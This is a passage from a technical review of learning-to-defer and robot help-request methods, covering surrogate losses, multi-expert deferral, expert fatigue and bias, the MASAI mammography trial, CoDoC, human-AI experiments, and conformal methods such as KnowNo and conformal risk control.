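The extra-class method ranks the options correctly in theory, but its estimate of the expert's accuracy can exceed 100%. If the expert is right with probability h, the ideal share for deferral is q = h/(1 + h), so h can be estimated as q/(1 − q). An imperfectly trained network that gives deferral a share of 0.6 therefore implies a 150% chance that the expert is right.

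Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick proposed a calibrated version in 2022. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes how this version replaces the shared scores with a separate yes-or-no question for each option ("Is it a cat?", "Is it a dog?", "Will the expert be right?"). Each estimate then stays between 0 and 1. Because the estimate of h is meaningful, the system can subtract a new fee from it and compare again if the fee changes after training, for example because the expert is busier than usual. The drawback is that the estimates for "cat" and "dog" need not add up to 1.

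### Choosing among several experts

When several experts are available, the system calculates each expert's chance of being right minus their fee. It defers to the expert with the highest result if that result exceeds the system's own chance of being right.

Mao and colleagues distinguish two ways to train a system that defers to experts. Single-stage methods train the model and the deferral rule together, so the model can specialize in cases the experts find hard. Two-stage methods take a finished model and learn only where to send each case. A company that rents a language model and can't retrain it has to use a two-stage method. The experts may also be larger, more expensive models, in which case the fee for consulting one is the cost of running it.

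Adding experts to the extra-class method can make the system worse. Its surrogate adds another reward for every expert who is right, but the shares given to all the answers and experts must add up to 1. Suppose the model gives an answer a 95% probability and one expert is right 80% of the time. The ideal shares are 0.53 for the answer and 0.44 for deferring. With ten identical experts, they are 0.11 for the answer and 0.09 for each expert. The order is still correct, but a small training error can now reverse it. Cases that many experts get right also have more influence on training, although they are often the easy ones.

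Montreuil and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose skills overlapped. The model alone was right about 91% of the time. As the number of experts rose from eight to 32, the extra-class system's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 71.2%, so it would have done better with no experts. The yes-or-no method's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 88.0%. Their method, which keeps one set of shares for the possible answers and a separate yes-or-no estimate for each expert, scored about 92% with any number of experts.

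An earlier fix rewarded only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right. This can exclude a specialist who is right in the same cases as a higher-scoring expert. In a simulation that Montreuil and colleagues designed to expose this problem, the earlier method never chose the rare specialist on cases that both experts could answer, while their own method almost always did.

With human answers from CIFAR-10H, the differences between methods were much smaller. The new method scored 96.2% and all but one of its rivals scored between 95.3% and 96.0%, compared with 89% for the model alone. Most of the benefit came from having people available rather than from the choice of surrogate. Here too, the answers labelled "expert 3" came from different workers for different photographs, so the system could not learn any individual's strengths.

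In other tests on pictures of clothing, single-stage and two-stage training with the researchers' loss function differed by less than 0.1 percentage points when the model and the deferral rule were separate networks. Letting the two share a network added at most about half a point. The researchers also set a penalty for consulting experts, and as they raised it, the share of cases the system handled itself rose from 77% to 94%, as intended.

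### Asking for information instead of a decision

Deferral gives the whole decision to one party, which can waste information that only the other has. In an example from Pugnana and colleagues, four diagnoses are equally likely, and two yes-or-no facts together determine which is correct. The machine receives only the first fact, from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor uses only the second, from the patient's history. Each can narrow the diagnosis to two possibilities, so each is right half the time, and so is the system, however it divides the patients between them. If the doctor tells the machine the second fact, the machine is always right.

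In this approach, called learning to ask, the person supplies information and the model makes the decision, so the request is a clarifying question instead of a deferral. The system needs a second model trained to use the person's input, and it asks when that model's expected error is lower than the first model's by a large enough margin.

On about 4,400 chest X-rays labelled by physicians, learning to ask was up to about five percentage points more accurate than learning to defer when the system received the share of physicians who had reported each of four conditions. It did no better when the simulated doctor gave only a verdict of healthy or not. Part of the gain may come from having more doctors, since the shares combine the judgments of at least three physicians, while the deferral system received a single simulated opinion.

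A system may also have to decide what to show the expert. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose an expert and a source of extra information together, with a penalty for each. Suppose one doctor is wrong 20% of the time unaided but only 5% of the time with a patient's earlier scans, and fetching the scans adds a penalty equal to 0.04 errors. Her error rate plus the penalty is 0.09, so the system should choose her over a colleague who is wrong 12% of the time and gains nothing from the scans. A system that first picked the better unaided doctor and then considered the scans would wrongly choose the colleague.

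### Missing records and unfamiliar experts

Standard training requires the expert's answer to every training case, which is expensive if the expert is a radiologist. In their CIFAR-10H test, Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for only 5,000 photographs. They trained a model on these to predict when the expert would be wrong, and used its predictions in place of human answers for the other 50,000.

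In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) train a deferral system using as few as 20 answers from each expert. One network summarizes how an expert handled a few cases, and another uses the summary to predict whether she would get a new case right. They then train the deferral system on these predictions. When a new expert arrives, the system adapts using a few of her past answers, without retraining. They report that it quickly approached the accuracy of a system trained on complete records.

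Their experts were simulated, though, and each was always right on eight categories of photograph and always wrong on the other two. Twenty examples, two from each category, are enough to show where such an expert is right and wrong. A real person who gets 16 of 20 cases right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 56% to 94%, and that overall figure doesn't show which cases she finds difficult.

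A system could instead learn while in use. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows experts to come and go and their reliability to change. After each case, the system gets feedback only on whether the option it chose was right. It therefore has to try options at random occasionally, because otherwise it would never detect improvement in an expert it had stopped choosing. Dang and colleagues prove that the system's average shortfall against the best fixed rule of its type shrinks toward zero. Under their general bound, reducing the shortfall tenfold takes roughly a thousand times as many cases.

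Each random trial picks either an answer or an expert. With ten possible answers and one expert, ten out of eleven random trials are guesses by the machine. Such guesses are acceptable when sorting photographs, but not when diagnosing patients or deleting files.

### Fatigue and workload

An expert's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. In the CIFAR-10H records, Mou and colleagues found nine workers who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

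The best policy has the same form as before, except that h(x) now depends on the time. If a radiologist's accuracy starts above 80% and falls below it by noon, a system that assumes 80% all morning will send her too few cases at eight o'clock and too many at noon. Mou and colleagues trained a network that tracks the time and whether the expert was right on recent deferred cases. They compared it with ordinary learning to defer, using simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three CIFAR-10H workers. For the worker whose accuracy fell sharply partway through, the network raised the system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%. The gains for the other two were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points.

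They then replayed each worker's 200 real answers in the original order. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance. This is better evidence than the simulation, because real answers also reflect which photographs each person found hard.

Most of the improvement came from giving the system the time. Without feedback on whether the expert was correct, the system lost at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from her usual pattern, but the system gets feedback only on cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it gets no evidence that she has recovered after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check.

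Another experiment used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist who tired over a working week. The average score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.79 to 0.84. The fatigue was exaggerated to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a hospital would probably be smaller.

In all these simulations, the expert's accuracy depended only on the time step, so she tired equally fast whether the system sent her five cases or 50. In reality, handling one case may make an expert less accurate on the next. Mou and colleagues describe 2026 work by Zheng Zhang and others that models a person's accuracy as a function of the work they have already done and limits how many cases the system can defer.

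Pugnana and colleagues derive the best way to choose which cases to defer when a human can take only a fixed number. If a radiologist can read 100 of the day's 1,000 scans, the system should send her up to 100, choosing those where her involvement most reduces the expected error and leaving out any where it would increase it. These often differ from the scans the model is least sure about, because some of those are too blurred for anyone to read. The limit has the same effect as a penalty on each referral, raised until the system sends no more scans than she can read. Their proof assumes that her accuracy doesn't depend on how many scans she reads.

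### Bias passed on from people

If an expert is prejudiced against a group, a system that defers to her passes on her prejudice. Madras and colleagues simulated a strongly biased expert and added a penalty to the training loss for differences in error rates between two groups. The system learned to defer at different rates for the two groups, which offset part of the expert's bias. This depended on the penalty, which the researchers could compute because they knew each person's group.

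Adding an unbiased expert to a model can make the system more biased. In their tweet experiment, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the model alone and three points for an expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the baseline method combined the two, the gap was 45 points. The combined gap can exceed both individual gaps if, for example, the expert resolves doubtful tweets from one group while the model keeps making mistakes on the other. With an expert who was less accurate on tweets in other kinds of English, the combined gap fell to 15 points. Learning to defer did not significantly reduce these gaps compared with the baseline.

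Bias in the "correct" answers is harder to detect. For tweets, these answers are people's judgments about what is offensive. If those people shared the expert's prejudice, her biased answers count as correct, and the system learns to treat her as especially reliable on the cases where she is unfair. Comparing her answers with the records can't reveal the bias, because both contain it. Mou and colleagues warn that the tweet dataset has known biases of this kind.

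### What replayed decisions cannot show

Researchers who replay recorded decisions assume that a person would give the same answer to a case whether she saw it among ordinary cases or among cases a machine had selected. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption.

In one experiment on chest X-rays, only about 3% of the training images belonged to the rarer class. Systems that handled 90% of all images still deferred between 38% and 48% of those in the rarer class to the doctor. This may be sensible, since a model with few examples of a condition is likely to be bad at recognizing it. But it means the doctor receives a very different mix of cases from the one in the recorded data.

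In a trial, 226 online participants each sorted 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each, one saw 90% smooth galaxies, and one saw 90% that were not smooth. The images for all three groups came from the same two pools, and nobody received feedback. Participants identified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but 62% when 90% were. Accuracy on the galaxies that were not smooth also fell when they made up 90% of the images. After a long run of identical answers, participants seem to have doubted themselves and switched when they shouldn't have. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, but the drop in accuracy was clear.

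An experiment that replayed recorded decisions would not have detected this effect. Based on the answers of the group that saw equal numbers of each kind of image, people should get about 73% right on a set that is 90% smooth, but the people who received such a set got 65%. If a model were right on 70% of those images, a system trained on the records would defer them to people and lose five percentage points of accuracy. To avoid this, its developer would have to measure people's accuracy on the cases the system hands over, and measure it again whenever a new fee or threshold changed the mix.

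## Trials with people who receive the deferred cases

To learn how people handle the cases a machine defers, researchers need trials in which people receive those cases. The largest such trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), took place in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Two readers find more cancers than one, but they double the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. MASAI tested whether a machine could choose which mammograms need a second reader.

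### How MASAI divided the work

In the trial reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), a computer randomly assigned each woman to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial program scored her mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read it if the score was 1 to 9, and two read it if the score was 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists saw only after a first look without the marks. Radiologists were told to call back the women in the riskiest 1% for more tests, except for obvious false alarms.

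A radiologist read every mammogram and made every decision to call a woman back. The machine only determined which women got a second opinion, so this is not quite deferral, in which the machine would decide some cases alone.

Interim results from the AI group, which had about 40,000 women at that point, show how well the score sorted them:

| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
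|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

About two thirds of the remaining readings were for the lowest-risk women, among whom radiologists found six cancers. Letting the machine clear these women by itself would save much more work, but MASAI didn't test that. The table also can't show how many cancers the single reader missed.

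### What the trial found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. An earlier paper, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), reports the numbers of cancers found and readings for the same women.

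| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom it cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The researchers decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly rules out an unacceptable rise but doesn't establish that the rate fell. In both groups, about 1.5% of women without cancer had false positives.

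The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret, because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, judging by the rates. If all those found had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers would have fallen much further. A later screening would probably have caught many of the extra cancers, and some might never have harmed the woman. Of the 76, 53 were invasive and 23 had not spread into surrounding tissue, though about half of those 23 were of the most aggressive grade.

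The number of readings fell by 44%. It could hardly have fallen by more than half, because one radiologist still read every mammogram. Nobody measured the time saved, but at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, it comes to about 970 hours.

MASAI used one AI program and one group of 16 mostly experienced radiologists. It also tested the triage, the visible scores and the marks together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women with similar results. Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back about as many women. The study did not assign women at random.

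### CoDoC, a retrospective simulation

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) goes further than MASAI by letting the machine decide some cases without a radiologist. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, designed it to work on top of an existing diagnostic model. It uses only the model's confidence score, not the image. It uses past cases with a score, a clinician's opinion and a confirmed diagnosis to learn at which scores the model was more reliable than the clinicians, which is the comparison behind learning to defer. It accepts the model's answer at those scores and defers to a clinician at the rest.

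Google DeepMind (2023) reports that CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives on a large set of British mammograms than the screening programme's own double reading, at the same rate of missed cancers. CoDoC also needed 66% less work from clinicians.

The evaluation of CoDoC used the judgments clinicians had already made about each mammogram in routine practice, so no radiologist received a case from the system. The real benefit would be smaller if clinicians are less accurate when they see only the doubtful cases, and it could be larger if knowing that a machine was unsure makes them more careful.

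### Telling people what the machine thinks

Dvijotham had earlier helped test whether such knowledge matters. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 online participants whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each participant judged 80 photographs that a model had deferred. They saw 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both the note and the prediction. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half.

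With no message, participants were right 58.4% of the time. The deferral note alone raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because people concentrated harder on a photograph they knew was difficult. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy, which averaged 57.8% in the two conditions that included it and 60.2% in the two that didn't.

The harm came from photographs the model had got wrong, where participants who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, 8.7 percentage points less than with no message. On photographs the model had got right, the prediction raised accuracy by only 5.1 points. People already tended to agree with the model on these, so the prediction could correct fewer mistakes. Participants also followed the model more when they were unsure. This is a form of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

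If those two effects hold for other mixes of photographs, showing the prediction helps only when the model is right on more than 63% of the cases it defers. The model was right on 58% of all the photographs this system would have deferred.

An approval request always reveals the machine's choice, and it is useful only if the person catches the machine's mistakes. In this experiment, seeing the machine's opinion did the most harm when the machine was wrong. Labelling photographs is very different from approving a deletion, but the result is still a reason for an agent that is very unsure to describe the options without giving its own guess.

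MASAI took the opposite approach and deliberately showed radiologists the risk score. Lång and colleagues wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected a low score to prevent false positives and a high one to make radiologists look harder. Showing the score seems to have done no harm, since false positives didn't rise. One likely reason is that MASAI's score was very informative, whereas the predictions in the Serengeti experiment were no better than chance. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the program. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, which avoided the issue by hiding the AI's result from the radiologists.

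### Changing which cases people see

In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023), 196 online participants each sorted 20 blurry pictures into 16 categories, such as bears and boats. A model trained on other people's recorded answers had delegated the pictures it predicted a person would classify better. One group knew its pictures had been delegated, a second received delegated pictures without knowing it, and a third received pictures chosen at random.

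| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, delegated pictures, informed | 84.5% |
| People, delegated pictures, not informed | 83.7% |
| People, random pictures | 67.1% |
| Model, delegated pictures | 60% |
| Model, all pictures | 75.8% |
| Model and informed people combined | 80.0% |

Hemmer and colleagues conclude that delegation improves people's performance, and attribute part of the gain to greater confidence in their own ability. But the third group saw different pictures, so the 17-point gap could arise simply because the model chose pictures that people find easy, which would also make them more confident. The experiment gives better evidence that the selection method works, because a model trained on recorded answers found pictures on which new people, working live, beat it by about 24 points.

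Telling people about the delegation made no detectable difference here. But with about 65 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of three or four points, like the one the deferral note produced in the Serengeti experiment. The pictures also suited the participants, who may have needed a warning less.

A changed mix of cases can also lower people's accuracy, as it did in the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues. Accuracy stayed level through the session, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix may be uneven, but didn't test whether this helps.

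MASAI also changed the mix of cases that radiologists read. In the interim results, they found cancer in about one in 1,000 of the women whose mammograms had a single reader, and in one in 14 of those with two. Experiments on visual search show that people miss more targets when targets are rare, so single readers could miss more cancers. If this happened in MASAI, it didn't raise the overall rate of interval cancers above the accepted limit.

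### How silence affects later advice

When an AI adviser abstains on one question, it can change how people treat its answer to the next. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied this with 455 participants who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants picked an option, saw a message from an AI adviser, and could then change their choice. Because participants always made the final decision, the experiment concerns abstention, not deferral.

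One group received the AI's advice on every question. The other group first read that the AI would advise only when it judged that doing so would help. This group then saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four questions, chosen at random. Both groups received advice on the last two questions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

The quarter of participants who rated their financial skills highest switched 38.2% of their answers if the AI had always advised them and 53.3% if it had sometimes abstained. Among the others, the rate fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' responses to abstention was statistically significant. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute it to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgment, an effort that abstention seems to reduce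 for people who consider themselves experts.

Another possible explanation is that some confident participants in the first group stopped listening because the AI had contradicted them for no good reason. Where it stayed silent for the second group, it recommended a different good option to the first group, even if its members had already chosen well. The AI's advice was also always sound. If it were less reliable, greater willingness to follow it could do harm.

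If a system's silence changes how people respond to its next message, a developer who adjusts the threshold for abstaining also changes how people use the answers the system still gives. A replay of recorded decisions can't capture this effect, because it treats each case separately.

### Time pressure and irreversibility

None of these experiments varied how much time people had, although deferral can easily leave them with too little. Bondi and colleagues estimate that a person needs about one second for an easy photograph and five to ten for a difficult one. Their system would cut a month's work from about 109,000 photographs to 1,000, but most of those would be difficult. A manager who allowed one second for each would schedule 17 minutes for a job that could take almost three hours. This problem would not show up in recorded answers if the people who gave them could take as long as they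 liked.

The experiments also didn't vary how much harm a mistake would do or whether anyone could undo it. A wrong answer about a galaxy or an imaginary credit card harmed nobody. In MASAI, errors could harm patients. Further tests can correct a false alarm, though they take time and cause some worry, while a missed cancer may spread before anyone finds it. But this difference was the same for every woman, and so was the score that triggered a second reading. The trial therefore can't show whether a lower cutoff would have been worth the extra work, or how the cutoff should change when an error is harder to repair.

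These studies also do not show whether people check more carefully when they know a decision is final. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same deferred cases and the same penalty for a mistake, but letting only one group correct its answers later. If the group that could not make corrections took longer and caught more of the machine's errors, people's answers before an irreversible action would be more reliable than their usual accuracy suggests. If that group approved just as quickly, asking people more often before such actions would add little protection.

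## Robot experiments with help requests

Robots may need physical help as well as human judgment. Stephanie Rosenthal and Manuela Veloso's CoBots, wheeled robots at Carnegie Mellon University, had no arms, so they asked passers-by to press elevator buttons. In 2014, Stefanie Tellex and colleagues studied how furniture-assembling robots should word their requests. A person who hears only "help me" won't know what to do when a robot can't reach a part. The robot modelled how a listener would interpret different sentences and picked one likely to lead them to the right object, such as "the white table leg that is on the black table".

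Robots have more trouble recognizing that they are about to make a mistake than recognizing limits that are known in advance, such as having no arms to press a button.

### Handing over control during training

In imitation learning, a robot learns a task by copying a person's demonstrations. It often does badly in situations the demonstrations didn't cover, so some methods let a person take over and show it how to recover. If she has to decide when to step in, she must watch the robot constantly. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot instead uses two tests to decide when she should step in.

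The novelty test uses several versions of the robot's control program, each trained on a different random sample of the demonstrations. If the versions output very different movements, the situation is probably unfamiliar. The risk test estimates the robot's chance of completing the task from its current position. It detects familiar situations that need precision, such as moving a fork close to someone's mouth.

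The supervisor chooses a target rate for requests, such as 1% of steps, and the robot sets each threshold so that only that share of its past situations exceeded it. Either test can trigger a request, so a 1% target can lead to requests on about 2% of steps. The robot takes control back only when its proposed movements are close to the person's and its estimated risk is below the median. This stricter standard keeps control from passing back and forth.

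In simulation, a robot had to thread a ring over a peg. After training with both tests, it succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts. It succeeded in 57 when a person had chosen when to intervene, and in 49 when the researchers removed either test. When it could ask for help, it succeeded in all 20 attempts. A real surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs. It succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help, which it requested an average of 0.4 times per attempt.

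Ten people also each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks and the players found 33 pairs of cards. The best results with any earlier method were 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs. The sample is small, but the interruptions took up real people's attention, unlike in the studies with simulated users.

The budget limits how often the robot asks for help. "Risk" here means only the chance of failing the task, so a robot that could injure somebody would ask about as often as one whose failures are harmless.

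### How KnowNo decides to ask

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) start from a target success rate instead of a budget. Their system, KnowNo, uses a language model to plan a robot's next step. For example, someone might tell the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter.

1. The language model writes four possible next steps with different meanings, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
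2. The model then treats the five options as a multiple-choice question, and the system records the probability it gives each letter. Comparing letters avoids a bias against longer sentences, which tend to have lower probabilities.
3. The system discards every option whose probability is below a cutoff.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks one of the remaining options or stops the robot if none is right.

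The researchers set the cutoff using conformal prediction. They collect calibration cases in which they know the right option, and score each case as one minus the probability the model gave that option. A high score means the model gave the right option a low probability.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the user accepts an error rate of 15%. The system takes the score at position (99 + 1) × 0.85, which is the 85th smallest. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains why this works. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has an 85% chance of being no higher than the 85th smallest calibration score. When it is, the system keeps the right option.

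If that score is 0.80, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20:

| Probability of plastic bowl | Probability of metal bowl | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.06 | Uses the plastic bowl |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | Asks |
| 0.12 | 0.84 | Uses the metal bowl |

In the third case, if the person meant the plastic bowl, the robot makes a dangerous mistake without asking. The 15% error rate allows for such mistakes.

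KnowNo can work even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A worse model gives the right options lower probabilities during calibration, which lowers the cutoff, so more options pass and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with two models that are now very old. When they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward options labeled D and E, KnowNo still met its 85% target for choosing correct plans, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

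### Success and help rates

In a simulation, a robot arm followed vague instructions for moving blocks and bowls, such as to move "a few blocks" or put one object "next to" another. Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options in order of probability until their total probability reaches a chosen level. KnowNo came closest to the 85% target overall. On the most ambiguous instructions, it needed up to 24% less help than the simpler method for the same success rate.

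They then tested two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the language model knew. The other, a mobile robot, put away or threw out items in an office kitchen.

| | Toy food | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plan | 76% | 87% |
| Task completed | 74% | 76% |
| Tasks with a request for help | 92% | 67% |
| Tasks with a request, simpler method | 100% | 81% |
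| Task completed without any help | 38% | 51% |

Help roughly doubled the success rate on the toy food tasks and raised it by half in the kitchen, but the robots asked for help on most tasks. In a third set-up, a two-armed robot given deliberately ambiguous instructions asked for help in nine of ten trials. These rates depend heavily on how many ambiguous instructions the researchers included, so we can't infer from them how often a robot would interrupt someone at home.

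A robot doesn't need to ask whether someone is sorting "vegetables" or "produce" if both go in the same bin. The system in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) combines possibilities that call for the same action before deciding whether to ask. It also adjusts how strongly the prediction model favors its top guesses, and lets the user limit the rates of both help requests and errors.

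In a simulated test of the method, a robot car and a human-driven car had to cross a room through narrow hallways. The robot succeeded in 86% of trials and asked for help in 27%. KnowNo succeeded in 87% but asked in 58%, and a robot that never asked succeeded in 59%. The user sets limits on both errors and questions, and if no setting satisfies both, the method can't provide its guarantee. The user then has to relax a limit or find a better prediction model.

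### What the guarantee covers

The basic guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. With 99 calibration cases and a 15% target, about 9% of calibration sets would give a robot that keeps the right option less than 80% of the time. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found this problem in experiments, where separately calibrated failure detectors met the guaranteed level on average but many of them missed it individually. Ren and colleagues corrected for this by using 400 cases and calibrating to a stricter target. To be 99% sure of an error rate below 15%, a developer with 400 cases has to calibrate for about 11%.

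The result is still an average over situations. Suppose 80% of a robot's tasks are routine, and it gets 95% of those right but only 45% of the harder ones. Its overall success rate is 85%, so it meets the target even though it fails more than half of the harder tasks. As with the risk guarantees for classifiers, the result also holds only if new situations resemble the calibration cases.

If a robot keeps the right option at each step of a five-step plan with a probability of 85%, and the steps are independent, it keeps the right option at all five steps only 44% of the time. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole plans. Each plan's score comes from the step where the right option had the lowest probability, so a cutoff that keeps the right option at that step also keeps it at all the others. Calibration assumes that every earlier step went correctly, which holds in use only if the person answers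 correctly whenever the robot asks.

If the robot asks for help on 67% of tasks and the person answers wrongly 5% of the time, the success rate could fall by about three percentage points. The robot also has to identify the objects and carry out the chosen action. The kitchen robot planned 87% of tasks correctly and completed 76%, and physical failures probably explain much of that gap.

In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) extended the method to teams of robots. In their system, S-ATLAS, the robots choose actions one at a time, and each robot's language model takes the earlier robots' choices as input. If more than one option remains for any robot, the team restarts the round in a different order. If this still happens after several orders, the system asks a person. With ten robots and ten possible actions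 each, the system scores 100 options per round, whereas planning for the whole team at once would require scoring ten billion combinations.

Wang, He and Kantaros report that S-ATLAS asked people for help less often than centralized versions of KnowNo, and that its advantage grew with the size of the team. But trying several orders for the robots to choose in may hide uncertainty. If the team accepts the first order that leaves every robot a single option, each order it tries is another chance to settle on a wrong option without asking for help.

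### Limiting harm instead of counting errors

KnowNo counts every failure equally, whether the robot spills a drink or burns someone's hand. Suppose the cutoff is 0.20, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.82 to handing someone her tea immediately and 0.15 to letting it cool first. Only the first option passes the cutoff, so the robot hands her the tea without asking, just as it would with a glass of water.

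Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction to limit the expected loss instead of the error rate. The developer assigns a loss to each mistake, up to a maximum B, and chooses an acceptable average loss α. The system then uses the least cautious setting λ that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration cases and R(λ) is their average loss at that setting. The second term allows for the possibility that the next case is as bad as it can be. If every mistake has a loss of 1, the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. With 99 cases and α at 0.15, the calibration set can contain at most 14 mistakes, which again gives the 85th smallest score.

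Suppose a spill has a loss of 1, a burn has a loss of 100, and the user accepts an average loss of 0.5 per task. With 99 calibration cases, the second term is 100/100 = 1, which is already too high. The robot would have to ask every time, even if it had made no mistakes in calibration. With 999 cases, the second term falls to 0.1 and the calibration losses can add up to 400, such as three burns and 100 spills. A 15% limit on errors would allow 149 burns. (Nobody needs to get burned during calibration, since researchers can label what each wrong choice would have cost.)

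A severe possible harm requires many more calibration cases. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) reduces this waste. It notes that the standard method assumes the same maximum loss at every setting, even though the worst possible loss may be much smaller when the system is cautious.

Limiting the average loss also doesn't focus the robot's questions on the tasks where mistakes do more harm. If all tasks share one cutoff, the burns lower it for tea and water alike, so the robot asks more questions about glasses too. To concentrate its questions on the tea, the robot has to multiply each option's probability by the harm from wrongly ignoring that option. The developer could calibrate a cutoff on that product in the same way.

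The original method also assumes that more caution never increases the loss, but a robot that stops to ask for help while a pot is boiling over may do more damage by waiting. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest treating each setting as though it had the worst loss found at that setting or any more cautious one. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) proves guarantees that don't need the assumption if the calibration procedure is stable enough.

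So far, researchers have mostly applied these methods to problems other than asking for help. *CHOIR* (2026) weights errors by severity when predicting injuries from road crashes. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) uses risk control to decide when a damaged robot should reject a route and use a fallback. This limits how often the robot selects an infeasible route, but not how likely the robot is to fall.

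Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, avoid the need for calibration cases by adjusting a robot's caution as it works. After each step, the setting changes by

η(ε − loss),

where a higher setting is bolder, ε is the acceptable average loss and η controls the speed of adjustment. If ε is 0.05, one loss of 1 makes the robot more cautious by as much as 19 steps without loss make it bolder. The long-run average stays near the target even if conditions change, as long as some setting is safe. In a simulation based on recorded pedestrians, the robot avoided collisions when it adjusted quickly enough but hit people when it adjusted too slowly. This method learns from harm that has already happened, so it suits frequent small losses much better than burns.

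### Robots that produce movements directly

KnowNo needs a short list of options. Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Their mistakes can also build up gradually, as when a gripper drifts away from a carrot.

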